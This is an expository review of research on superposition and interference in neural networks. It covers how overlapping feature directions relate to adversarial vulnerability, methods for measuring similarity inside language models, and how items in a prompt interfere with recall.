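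Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, checked whether real language models follow the 1/√m rule. They examined the vectors that a model's last layer uses to score each possible next token (a word or part of a word). They used models with up to about 70 billion parameters from four open families: GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and Qwen2.5, the newest from 2024. The average squared overlap between the vectors was roughly proportional to 1/m, as expected if typical overlaps shrink as 1/√m. The size-dependent part of the models' prediction error shrank at nearly the same rate, as 1/m^0.91.

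This is good evidence that superposition occurs in real models, but an average over all pairs of tokens is a poor guide to the overlap between any particular pair. In the toy networks that Liu and colleagues trained, the most common features overlapped little and rarer ones overlapped more. They also expect training to make the vectors of some tokens more alike because those tokens appear in similar contexts, as "cats" and "dogs" do after "I like". The pairs that a model is most likely to confuse may therefore overlap more than average. Larger models won't necessarily have smaller overlaps, because models beyond about 70 billion parameters seem to have grown mainly by adding layers, not dimensions.

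In a network with superposition, some connections between features serve no purpose and exist only because the features' directions overlap. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, trained two toy networks from different random starting points. The useful connections were similar in both networks, but the accidental ones were not. Earlier Anthropic work had found much the same pattern in a single-layer language model. Some of that model's accidental connections seemed to be as strong as useful ones, so they could not be identified by size alone. Olah and colleagues call their findings very preliminary. If they hold for large models, developers would have to predict some errors separately for each model, because the overlaps that cause them would differ between training runs.

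### When interference helps

Most of the networks described so far learned from independent features, but in real text some words tend to appear together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on Wikipedia. They took passages of 20 lines or paragraphs and recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each. The network had to compress these 10,000 yes-or-no values into a vector of 200 to 1,000 numbers, in the main examples, and then restore them.

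The networks placed words that often occur together close to each other. Words about sport formed one cluster and proper names another, while the months formed a circle in calendar order. This arrangement creates the largest overlaps between features that are often present together, where interference can help. A passage that contains "December" is more likely than most to contain "Christmas", so interference between the two tends to move the reading in the right direction. When a passage lists all the months, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel out.

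The network depended heavily on interference from other words to reconstruct "Beatles". It barely reconstructed the word when it was the only one in the input, but in real passages its output for the word explained more than half of the variation in whether the word was present. Interference improved that output in 81% of the test passages that mentioned the Beatles. The bias and the ReLU suppressed false positives in passages that contained similar words but did not mention the band.

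The same arrangement makes unusual inputs harder to restore. "Christmas" on its own got a reading of only 0.2 out of 1, and words such as "December" and "Day" had to supply the rest. The network also needed a bias strong enough to avoid reporting "Christmas" when those words appeared without it, which weakened the reading when "Christmas" appeared in an unusual context. The network could not restore "mbar", a unit of air pressure, at all without related terms such as "barometric".

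To predict errors, a developer would need to know how often features occur together as well as how similar they are. If two similar features usually occur together, their overlap helps with ordinary inputs, and errors are more likely on unusual ones, where one feature appears without the other or alongside something unexpected. The benefit of overlap agrees with Osgood's finding that similar cues help people who have to give the same response to both.

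Elhage and colleagues found that their networks tended to put correlated features at right angles, placed them close together only when space was short, and merged them when there was even less space. In the networks trained on Wikipedia, the months similarly moved towards right angles as Prieto and colleagues widened the narrow layer, while Roman numerals kept their ordered arrangement for longer. Two features can therefore have similar representations in a narrow model and nearly unrelated ones in a wider model.

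The arrangement also depends on the training method. Weight decay, a common technique that penalises large weights, favours arrangements that rely on shared patterns in the data. Keeping 10,000 words apart takes a vector of length about 1 for each, so the squared lengths add up to about 10,000, whereas an arrangement that relies on shared patterns can work with a total equal to the number of dimensions. The clusters of related words were clear at 200 dimensions and weaker at 800, but came back at 800 when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

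Representations can also be similar for reasons unrelated to lack of space. In another experiment, a network learned to give the direction from one US city to another, such as north-west from Denver to Seattle. It encoded each city's coordinates, so nearby cities had similar vectors even though the training data did not pair them more often than distant ones. A language model might likewise represent blood-pressure readings of 125 and 128 similarly because the numbers are close.

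A network can also place a word in the right cluster while barely representing the word itself. In the Wikipedia networks, even poorly reconstructed words were close to others on the same subject, and medical terms formed their own group within the sciences. Such a network encodes that a passage is about medicine more reliably than which medical term was used. A language model that represents words this way might replace one drug name with another, although the experiment did not test this.

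### Predicting errors from geometry

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested whether the angles between features can predict errors. They studied adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. In their toy task, each input contains evidence for several classes, and the network has to name the class with the most evidence. The evidence passes through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes, so the class directions overlap.

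Suppose that an attacker wants the network to answer k when the right answer is j. The most effective small change alters the evidence for every class c in proportion to:

v_c · (v_k − v_j)

Suppose class 1 points along (1, 0), class 2 points along (0, 1), and the attacker wants the model to mistake class 1 for class 2. The difference between the two directions is (−1, 1). If class 3 points along (0.71, 0.71), its dot product with this difference is 0, and the attacker gains nothing by changing the evidence for it. If class 3 points along (0.71, −0.71), the dot product is about −1.4, so reducing the evidence for class 3 works better than changing the evidence for class 1 or class 2, whose dot products are −1 and 1. Class 3's cosine similarity to class 1 is 0.71 in both cases, so that similarity alone cannot predict the effect, which depends on how much more class 3 resembles one of the other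 two classes than the other.

Stevinson and colleagues compared the predicted changes with those that a standard automated attack found by repeatedly adjusting the input to increase the network's error. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Random changes scored about 0. These networks are linear, and both methods use the same weights to find the direction that most quickly leads to an error, which makes the close match less surprising. But the match was just as close in versions of the two larger networks with a ReLU. Two other attacks, without direct access to the network's gradients, matched the prediction less well, at 0.79 and 0.55 in the largest network.

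Geometry also predicted whether an attack on one network would work on another. If the angles between classes are the same in both networks, the best attack should be the same too, even if all the directions in one are a rotated version of those in the other. To test this, the researchers trained networks from different random starting points on three kinds of data:

- With independent classes, each network arranged its directions differently, and 5% of attacks transferred.
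- With classes that occurred in pairs, the arrangements were more alike, and 33% transferred.
- With a single cyclic pattern linking all the classes, the networks reached nearly the same geometry, and 98% transferred.

The data changed along with the geometry, so these figures alone can't show which was responsible. But in the toy model, one can prove that shared geometry is enough.

Image classifiers fit the theory less closely. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer before the output of a vision transformer and used the angles between classes to predict the side effects of each attack. For instance, one attack that changed the model's prediction from "truck" to "car" also made "ship" more likely and "horse" less likely. In a model with ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. With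 100 classes, the correlation fell from 0.61 at 20 dimensions to 0.34 at 100.

The narrowest layer also cut the ten-class model's accuracy from 89% to 59%, which might have affected the result. But in ResNet-50, another type of classifier, the correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.33 while accuracy stayed above 94%. The effect also doesn't require a narrow layer. Strong weight decay made an ordinary vision transformer use about 6 effective dimensions instead of 29, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

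Geometry predicted the form of these attacks much better than their success rate. As the layer before the output widened from two to ten dimensions, the average overlap between the ten classes fell from 0.61 to 0.12, but the share of attacked images that the model classified correctly rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. The attacks must have exploited something other than overlap between the final class directions, possibly including interference in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a model vulnerable.

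Extensive pretraining also weakened the pattern. When training started from a vision transformer pretrained on 14 million images, accuracy on the ten classes was close to 100%. The classes were then spaced almost equally, in an order that varied between training runs, and the meaningful structure was gone. Language models are also extensively pretrained, so the results from small classifiers may overstate how well geometry would predict language models' errors.

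Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and the networks became easier to attack. Training on attacked inputs reduced superposition. In one comparison, a network without this training had about twice the average overlap between features of one with it.

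The amount of superposition only partly explained how vulnerable networks were to attack. Vulnerability dropped when features formed opposite pairs, and networks trained to resist attacks were often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could measure superposition only indirectly, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features. The autoencoder worked better on more robust classifiers. This fits their claim that superposition makes networks vulnerable, but they could not directly change the superposition in ResNet18 to see whether its vulnerability changed.

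An attacker can search for combinations of features that natural inputs never contain. Errors such as misreading a patient's log occur on ordinary text, where interference should usually be smaller because most features are absent. A measure that predicts attacks well might therefore predict everyday errors poorly.

### What the toy models leave out

Researchers know the features in a toy model because they chose them. In a language model, they have to find the features using probes or sparse autoencoders, and any mistake carries over into the overlaps they measure. Elhage and colleagues themselves thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

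Toy networks are also shallow. A large language model passes its vectors through dozens of layers, and later layers might add to interference from earlier ones or filter it out before it affects the answer. Gorton and Lewis argue that an attacker can exploit overlap at each layer so that small disturbances build up, but this may not happen with ordinary inputs.

Toy models leave out retrieval over a long text, which is their most important omission for a task like the blood-pressure log. A toy network receives all its features at once and reads out every one, so it never has to pick one item from many at different positions. The networks trained on Wikipedia could record that "triage", "120" and "128" all appeared in a passage, but not which reading came from triage. The interference sum therefore describes how stored features overlap, not how items compete to be retrieved. It could help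 explain the influence of the other letters in Gong's experiment, but not why a model would attend to an outdated reading.

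## Choosing how to measure similarity inside a model

A toy network has only one narrow layer, so researchers have few choices when measuring similarity in it. A language model has a different vector for every token at every layer, and two items can look similar at one layer or token and unrelated at another. Developers should decide which vectors to compare, and how, before they look at the errors.

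### Which token and layer to read

A language model processes text from left to right, so its vector at "Paris" in "Paris Hilton" cannot yet reflect that the name belongs to a person. Researchers therefore usually take a name's vector from its last token. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) also uses the last token, but repeats the sentence first so that the second mention comes after all of the context. This gives a fuller representation of the name, but few users would write a prompt that repeats the sentence.

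The vector at a name matters only in the layers where the model still uses it. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) tested this in four models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, the newest from 2024. In a prompt such as "The capital of France is", Agarwal replaced one vector with its counterpart from the same prompt about Japan. In early and middle layers, replacing the vector at the name switched the answer in 90–100% of cases, compared with about 2% for the vector at the final token. In late layers, the figures were 2–4% at the name and 88–97% at the final token. The effect moved from the name to the final token around layer 18 to 20 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B, but at layer 32 of 36 in Qwen2.5-3B, so a layer number that suits one model may not suit another.

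For stored facts, this favours reading the name's last token in early or middle layers. Slightly later layers may be better for names that the model has to copy from the prompt. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) found that copying happens in the second half of the layers, although it also depends on earlier layers attending to the same name.

No single token represents a whole request, so researchers usually use the model's internal representation at the last token. Xue and colleagues did this for refusals and averaged the cosine similarity over all layers from the 15th onwards. Averaging avoids relying on one layer, but it can hide large differences between layers. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) compared the same two directions at each layer of a model. Their similarity, after a correction described below, was 0.47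 at the lowest layer, about zero at layer 9 and −0.23 at layer 30.

There may be no ideal layer at which to measure similarity. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) reports finding no point at which Phi-2, a small model from 2023, completes its representation of an entity. It is safer to choose several layers in advance and check that they rank the items in the same order. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) ranked four kinds of invented names by their similarity to real cities and got the same order at every layer except the earliest.

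### Single vectors, averages or features

The simplest option is to compare the vectors of two individual prompts. But these vectors reflect wording and tone as well as content, so two questions may look alike only because both are polite. Averaging over many phrasings of each item removes much of this effect, provided that the individual vectors point in roughly the same direction. The vectors (1, 3) and (1, −3) do not, and their average, (1, 0), has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with each. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses the mean of such similarities to check how well an average direction represents the examples used to compute it. Averaging also removes whatever is specific to one prompt, so a developer who wants to predict which phrasing a model will refuse needs the individual vectors as well.

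Developers can instead compare feature directions, which isolate one property. To find a direction with a probe, they need labelled examples, and they should keep all versions of an item together in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, the probe may detect the item rather than the property. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) takes this precaution and also trains a probe on shuffled labels. That probe should do no better than guessing.

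Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a probe's weights are not the same thing as the direction of the feature it detects. Suppose a model represents "harmful" as (1, 0) and "about crime" as (1, 1). The cosine similarity of these directions is 0.71. A probe with weights (1, −1) gives 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "about crime", so it detects harm with no interference from the topic, even though the directions overlap.

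A sparse autoencoder finds features without labels and provides, for each one, a direction and a record of when it is active. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that direction and activity can vary independently. Two features may have the same direction and never be active together, or be at right angles and always be active together. In the toy models, overlap did harm only when features were active together, so a developer should record both direction and activity.

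### Centring and whitening

Raw cosine similarity is misleading when all the vectors share a large component. For example, if a = (10, 1, 0), b = (10, 0, 1) and c = (10, −1, 0), the cosine of a with b is 0.99 and the cosine of a with c is 0.98, so all three look nearly identical. Centring removes the shared component by subtracting the average over many items. If that average is (10, 0, 0), the vectors become (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, −1, 0). The cosine of a with b is then 0, and the cosine of a with c is −1.

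The problem is common in real models. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) measured the similarity between the centres of clusters of internal vectors in Pythia-160m, a very small model from 2023. The mean cosine was 0.362 before centring and 0.002 afterwards. Vectors from separate text-embedding models need correcting too. In *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of research papers on transport, randomly chosen pairs of papers had a median cosine of 0.833. Subtracting the average, removing the strongest remaining direction and rescaling each dimension reduced the median to −0.010.

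Centring also makes sense given how attention works. Removing a component that all the keys share doesn't change the attention weights, because that component adds the same amount to every score and the weights depend only on differences between scores. But if a developer computes the average only from harmful requests, centring may remove the feature that makes the model refuse.

Even after centring, a few dimensions with unusually large variation can dominate the result. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found such "rogue dimensions" in the language models of the time, and correcting for them brought similarity closer to human judgements. Suppose that two centred vectors are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and that across many items the first number has a standard deviation of 10 and the second a standard deviation of 1. The cosine is 0.98. Dividing each number by its standard deviation gives (1, 1)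 and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. Whitening does this for every direction and also allows for dimensions that vary together:

whitened cosine of u and v = uᵀΣ⁻¹v / √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u × vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each pair of dimensions varies together. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment* estimates a separate Σ for each layer from 600 prompts and adds 0.001 to its diagonal to make the matrix invertible. But 600 vectors vary in at most 599 directions, and most language models have thousands of dimensions. The added constant then determines how heavily all the other directions count, so it is worth using a larger sample and trying several constants.

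In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), whitening reduced the mean cosine between random vectors to between 0.001 and 0.040 in all seven models tested. But it may remove too much. The LessWrong post *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* whitened the vectors that Gemma-2B, a small 2024 model, uses to score output tokens. Nearly everything ended up at right angles, including joy and sadness, categories of random objects, and even vectors from an untrained model. A whitened cosine near zero may therefore be weak evidence about the model. The model also doesn't whiten its own vectors before using them, so whitening can discount an overlap that affects the output. Whitening is better used as a check on centred cosine than as a replacement for it.

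### Similarity as the readout sees it

The cosine similarity between a model's internal vectors can change without changing the model's output. For example, a model might score two possible answers by taking the dot product of a context vector, (6, 2), with the answer vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). The scores are 8 and 4. If we divide the first number of the context vector by 3 and multiply the first number of each answer vector by 3, the scores stay the same, but the cosine similarity of the two answers rises from 0 to 0.8. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, show that many such changes leave a model's output the same. Training depends only on the output, so it does not determine which cosine similarity is right.

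Yao and colleagues show that queries and keys in attention have the same freedom. The cosine similarity of two keys therefore depends on arbitrary details of how the model stores its numbers, but the dot product of each key with the query does not. This freedom does not affect the residual stream, where cosine remains a reasonable choice.

One solution is to compare what two directions do to the output. Suvorikova and colleagues use the Jacobian, J, a matrix that records how much each output changes when each internal number changes slightly. They multiply both directions by it and then take the cosine:

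readout-weighted cosine of u and v = (Ju · Jv) / (‖Ju‖ × ‖Jv‖)

If the output depends only on the sum of a vector's two entries, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles but have the same effect, and their readout-weighted cosine is 1. This measure is closer to the definition of interference than plain cosine is. However, the Jacobian describes only small changes, and it usually differs between inputs, so developers need to average over many prompts.

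The calculation is much simpler when the monitor is a linear probe, because the probe's weights are the readout. With several probes, one can project each vector onto the span of their weights. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) does this for images.

Cosine also ignores length, although a longer vector interferes more. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) notes that cosine sometimes works better than the dot product and sometimes worse. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) tested whether changes in a model's internal vectors could predict if its answers were correct. In the Qwen3 reasoning models, from 2025, the size of the changes predicted correctness much better than their direction did. In some older models,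 direction did as well or better. Recording both size and direction takes little extra work.

### Combining many competitors into one score

An item usually has many competitors, and each way of combining their similarities reflects a different hypothesis about how they interfere with it. The similarity of the nearest neighbour alone is the right score if only the strongest competitor can displace the target. Xue and colleagues studied refusal triggers using the mean similarity of the k most similar competitors, with k between 5 and 20, which assumes that a small group matters. Kaplan and colleagues' theory of forgotten facts uses the sum of squared overlaps, which assumes that many small disturbances in random directions add up like noise.

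The choice can reverse a prediction. In this invented example, each score puts a different item at greatest risk:

| Competitors' similarities | Nearest | Mean of top 5 | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 0.9, nine at 0.1 | **0.90** | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| Ten at 0.5 | 0.50 | **0.50** | 2.50 |
| A hundred at 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | **4.00** |

For items in a prompt, attention already provides a way to combine the competitors' scores, which is to add up their exponentials and divide by the exponential of the target's score. In the blood-pressure log, the two outdated readings together get about 1.6 times as much weight as the current one.

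Any score should exclude competitors that call for the same response as the target, since similarity to those tends to help. Squaring an overlap discards its sign, so a sum of squares would count even the helpful overlaps in Prieto and colleagues' networks as a danger.

### Plain predictors to beat

Measuring similarity inside a model is worthwhile only if it predicts errors better than information that is easier to get. Six plain predictors deserve a place in every comparison:

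- **Shared tokens and spelling.** Two drug names with most of their letters in common often share tokens, which may be enough to make their vectors similar.
- **Similarity from an outside text-embedding model.** If this works equally well, there is no need to look inside the model that makes the errors.
- **Frequency in training data.** Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that cosine understates the similarity of frequent words in BERT, an early language model. Frequency can also affect errors directly, so it may create a false link between the two or hide a real one.
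- **Prompt length**, including the distance between an item and the question about it.
- **Alarming keywords**, such as "steal" or "break into".
- **Question difficulty.** One measure is the error rate without any competitors. Another is the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and the best wrong one, since a small disturbance can close a small gap.

Internal similarity reflects more than simple word statistics. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compared how different families of models arrange words according to their effect on the output. Agreement in the late layers was 0.78, where 1 is perfect, and fell only to 0.72 after the researchers removed the part explained by how often words occur together and by GloVe, an older set of word vectors. This agreement between models does not by itself show that internal similarity predicts their errors.

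### Four errors of method

Choosing the best layer on the test data can make a useless measure appear to predict errors. With 100 test items, a measure unrelated to errors will typically show a chance correlation of about 0.1, positive or negative. The highest of 32 such correlations, one per layer, will be about 0.2 if the layers are independent, and somewhat less in practice because neighbouring layers are alike. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) studied this problem in comparisons between models in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. To correct for it, they shuffle the data many times, repeat the whole search over layers each time, and check whether the real maximum exceeds the shuffled ones. If the chosen layer loses its advantage on new items, it probably scored highest by chance.

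Gröger and colleagues also found that wider models can look more alike because their vectors have more dimensions. After they corrected for both problems, models trained on images and models trained on text still matched in which items were nearest neighbours, but not in the distances between items. A ranking of competitors may therefore be more dependable than the exact similarities. Similarity scores for whole models are also a poor guide to behaviour. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) reports correlations from −0.20 to 0.52 between CKA, a standard similarity measure, and the similarity of the models' predictions.

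Measuring similarity after the error has formed is also a mistake. Late in the model, the final token's vector largely determines the answer, so a vector that resembles an outdated reading may already contain the wrong answer. Training raises the same problem. Xue and colleagues measured similarity in a model they had already trained to refuse, and that training might have moved the refused questions closer to the refusal triggers. Kaplan and colleagues avoided this by measuring the original model. Similarity that predicts errors only in the last layers, or only after training, is a warning sign of this problem.

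Developers can also mistake information that a probe can detect for information that the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B, a 2024 model. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to list the features most aligned with the probe and those that most affected the model's true-or-false answers. Only about 12% of the features were on both lists. Removing shared features flipped 13–27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing an equal number of features found only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. On held-out data, the gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller, at 12% against 8.5%.

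Probe accuracy, whether high or low, cannot show whether a layer affects the model's behaviour. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found parts of image models that changed the prediction when replaced, although probes recovered little from them. Removing or replacing the direction a probe uses tests whether the model uses it too. If the probe's output changes but the model's behaviour doesn't, similarity along that direction is unlikely to explain errors.

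Finally, a sparse autoencoder may have missed the relevant features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three types found 7–9% of the features and the best found 43%, nearly all of them common ones. Yet all four reconstructed the data well, accounting for about 71% of its variation. A similarity score based on such features could easily miss a rare harmful pattern. A developer can check whether any feature responds to known examples of the pattern, and whether an autoencoder with random directions predicts errors just as well. On standard tests with real language models, Korznikov and colleagues' random versions came close to the fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability.

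### A default recipe

1. Use the model as it is before the training, or the step in the prompt, that might cause the error.
2. Choose several early or middle layers in advance. Read the last token of each item or request, and average over about ten phrasings.
3. Subtract the average of a large and varied sample, then calculate cosine similarity.
4. Leave out competitors that call for the same response, and combine the rest with the score that fits the hypothesis.
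5. Compare the result with the plain predictors on new items.

If different layers order the items differently, replacing vectors as Agarwal did can show which layers control the answer. Whitening is worth trying if a few dimensions account for most of the cosine, and the dot product is worth adding if the vectors differ greatly in length. Attention scores are a better choice than cosine when the model has to pick an item from the prompt. When the readout is a monitor with known weights, those weights should define the similarity.

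## Confusing items within a prompt

A language model can look back at every item in its prompt but still return the wrong one. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs*, which evaluates 15 leading models, suggests that this may happen because items interfere with each other while a model is working on them, even if it keeps all of them perfectly. Researchers have looked for such interference in lists of updates, sets of overlapping facts, series of letters and pictures of several objects.

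### Repeated updates to one label

Wang and Sun's lists paired category names with members of each category. A list might contain "visual art: Braque", "tools: plunger" and "visual art: Pollock", with the updates to different categories mixed together. When all the updates to one category came in a row, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a number of updates that differed between models, then dropped to almost zero.

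To rule out prompt length as the cause, they kept the list the same and varied how many of its 46 labels the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick, a 2025 model, was almost always right about two labels but got less than 5% right when asked for all 46. Neither prompt length nor the number of outdated values per label can explain this drop, because both were constant. Having to give many answers at once evidently makes the task harder, and a measure of how similar each value is to its competitors would not capture this.

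Chattaraj and Raj used similar lists, giving 39 models between 3 and 300 values for each label and asking for either the first value or the latest. With three values, the models got about 94% right on both questions. With 300, they got 25% of the first values right and 3% of the latest. All 39 models did better overall on first values. People usually show the reverse in comparable tests, with new learning disrupting old memories more than old memories disrupt new learning.

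Both questions used the same lists, so a score based only on the similarity between values would predict about the same error rate for both. The large difference must come from something else, probably position. In a transformer, every later token can attend to the earliest ones. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that this gives early values an advantage, but they did not examine the models' attention.

Some models did much better than average. Chattaraj and Raj summarised each model's accuracy across all list lengths in a score with a maximum of about 188. Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly as high for latest values (170) as for first values (178). The seven Claude models in the study had the seven highest scores for latest values. This pattern within one company's models suggests that training can reduce the problem, even if the transformer design makes it likely.

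At the other extreme, OpenAI's o1 scored 186 for first values and 22 for latest values. A model that was always right with three values per label and always wrong with ten or more would score about 22. That collapse is strangely abrupt for a strong reasoning model and may reflect a failure to finish the answer, since Wang and Sun found that reasoning models often ran out of room for output on this task. Individual models' scores also need some caution. GPT-5 has the same first-value score as o1, although its accuracy with 300 values was 38% and o1's was 100%. An accuracy of 38% at that length should have reduced GPT-5's score to about 182 at most.

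Larger models were better at recalling first values. Size explained 49% of the variation between models on first values, but only 6% on latest values. Wang and Sun had found a clearer benefit of size for latest values, but in a different set of models. The length of text a model can accept made no difference in either study. The newest models in these comparisons are GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, both from 2025. Guo and colleagues found that the problem persists in the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, at least on logs of about 2,000 operations.

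### Where the wrong values come from

As described earlier, 56% of the errors on latest values were older values of the same label, and less than 1% came from other labels. This looks like strong support for similarity-based interference, but the models may also have used categories to rule out values from other labels. Each label was a category, so its older values belonged to the same category as the right answer. A model could reject "hammer" as the current value of "visual art" because a hammer is not art. In a patient's log, heart rates and blood pressures are both plain numbers, so a model might mix up the labels more often.

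The two studies disagree about which old values models give as wrong answers. Wang and Sun found that, after few updates, these were mostly values from just before the latest one. Chattaraj and Raj found that with three values per label, the wrong answers came mainly from the beginning of the list. With more updates, the average position of the wrong answers moved towards the middle, as it would if the models picked old values from anywhere in the list. Wang and Sun also saw more and more invented values as accuracy collapsed, whereas Chattaraj and Raj found hardly any.

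An average can also hide how much accuracy varies between sessions. With 200 or more values per label, accuracy on latest values in any one session tended to be either above 85% or below 5%. Across both questions, more than 97% of wrong answers gave no sign of uncertainty, so a user would have little warning.

Telling the model to ignore old values barely helps. When Wang and Sun inserted an instruction to forget all previous updates to a label, accuracy with 100 updates rose by less than ten percentage points. Errors also clustered around the instruction, with models often giving a value from just before it. Inserting a fake exchange worked much better: a question about the current values, an invented answer and a new request, which made the earlier updates seem to belong to a finished task. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well with 150 updates as it normally did with 30 to 45. The old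 values were still just as similar to the new ones, so the improvement must have come from the apparent boundary between tasks.

*Learning to Forget* (Xie, 2026) proposes changing the model instead. It adds a component that compares stored entries by cosine similarity and marks an entry as possibly outdated when a later one closely resembles it. The component also helps a small network set how much attention each entry gets. With ten updates, this raised accuracy to 97%, while five alternatives stayed below 18%. The test used a transformer with 793,000 parameters, thousands of times smaller than an ordinary language model, so it is weak evidence about current systems.

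### Many facts about one object

In a fan experiment, facts that share a cue compete with one another, but all of them are true because none replaces another. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani gave GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, a list of facts that each placed a person or object somewhere, then asked whether particular pairs had been on the list. Half of the test pairs were real, and the rest were foils that combined an object and a location from different facts.

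The first experiment used 32 facts about people and places. Accuracy fell from 99% when each person and place appeared once to 92% when each appeared twice. The second used made-up names for objects and locations, so that the model could not rely on prior knowledge, and raised the fan (the number of facts each name appears in) from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 accepted 97.0% of the real pairs at a fan of 1 and 98.8% at a fan of 20, but the share of false pairs it accepted rose from 16.9% to 52.5%.

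These rates correspond to a fall in sensitivity (d′) from about 2.8 to 2.2, so the model became worse at telling real pairs from foils. It also became more inclined to say yes, since it accepted more pairs of both kinds. False alarms rose from a fan of 3 onwards, but sensitivity did not fall steadily as the fan grew. Someone who looked only at false alarms would overestimate the loss of sensitivity.

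The result fits global-matching models of human memory better than it fits ACT-R. In ACT-R, each extra fact weakens the cue, so support for the real pairs should fall. Cao and colleagues measured support as the log odds that the model would say yes. It rose from 6.6 to 8.3 for real pairs and from −4.7 to about 0 for foils.

A global-matching model predicts that both will rise. Suppose it raises each partial match to the third power, as in the earlier "cat-river" example. A fact that shares only the object or only the location with the test pair then adds 0.5³ = 0.125. With a fan of N, the totals are:

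real pair = 1 + 2(N − 1) × 0.125

foil = 2N × 0.125

At a fan of 1, the real pair scores 1 and the foil scores 0.25. At a fan of 20, they score 5.75 and 5. The foil at a fan of 20 scores far above the real pair at a fan of 1, so a model with a fixed threshold would accept it. The formula only partly fits GPT-4.1's results, because it keeps the gap between the real pair and the foil constant, while in GPT-4.1 the gap narrowed from 11.3 to about 8.3.

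People also accept more foils as the fan grows. In an experiment by Reder and Ross, false alarms rose from 9% at a fan of 1 to 22% at a fan of 4, but hits did not change consistently. In one by Wickelgren and Corbett, hits also fell, from 98% to 90%, which fits ACT-R better.

Two features of the GPT-4.1 experiment make its results harder to interpret. First, an object with a fan of 20 appears in 20 facts, so it is mentioned 20 times as often as an object with a fan of 1. The model may have accepted foils because their parts were familiar, not because the facts interfered with each other. Second, 20 objects and 20 locations allow only 400 pairs, and at a fan of 20 the list should have contained all of them, leaving none for foils. The foils at that level must have differed in some way from the simple recombinations at lower levels, so the 52.5% figure is less certain than the general rise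 with fan.

The length of the test mattered about as much as the fan. All the questions came in one conversation, and false alarms rose from 13% near the start to 65% near the end. The questions were in random order, so the rise does not explain the effect of the fan. But a developer who tested low-fan facts first and high-fan facts last could easily mistake one effect for the other.

### Looking at the right letter and misreading it

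None of these experiments shows what goes wrong inside a model. To study that, researchers have used the N-back task, the letter-matching task described earlier, where N is the number of places back. In the 2-back version, the last letter of "r, t, m, t" is a match. The last letter of "r, t, m, r" is a lure, because the other "r" is three places back.

The attention-precision account is that the model cannot attend precisely enough to the right letter. Attention gives some weight to every position, so if neighbouring positions have similar scores, some of the weight goes to the wrong letter. Gong and Zhang trained small transformers on the task and proposed, in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* (2024), that attention might limit performance in this way. The interference account is that the model attends to the right letter, but the other letters still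 influence its decision.

Xiong and colleagues found evidence for interference in various language models. The models' errors were biased towards recent items, and suppressing information about the letters improved performance. They also trained a two-layer transformer to do the task perfectly, so the transformer design does not make the errors inevitable. But a bias towards recent items could also come from imprecise attention. Gong therefore designed experiments for which the two explanations predict different results.

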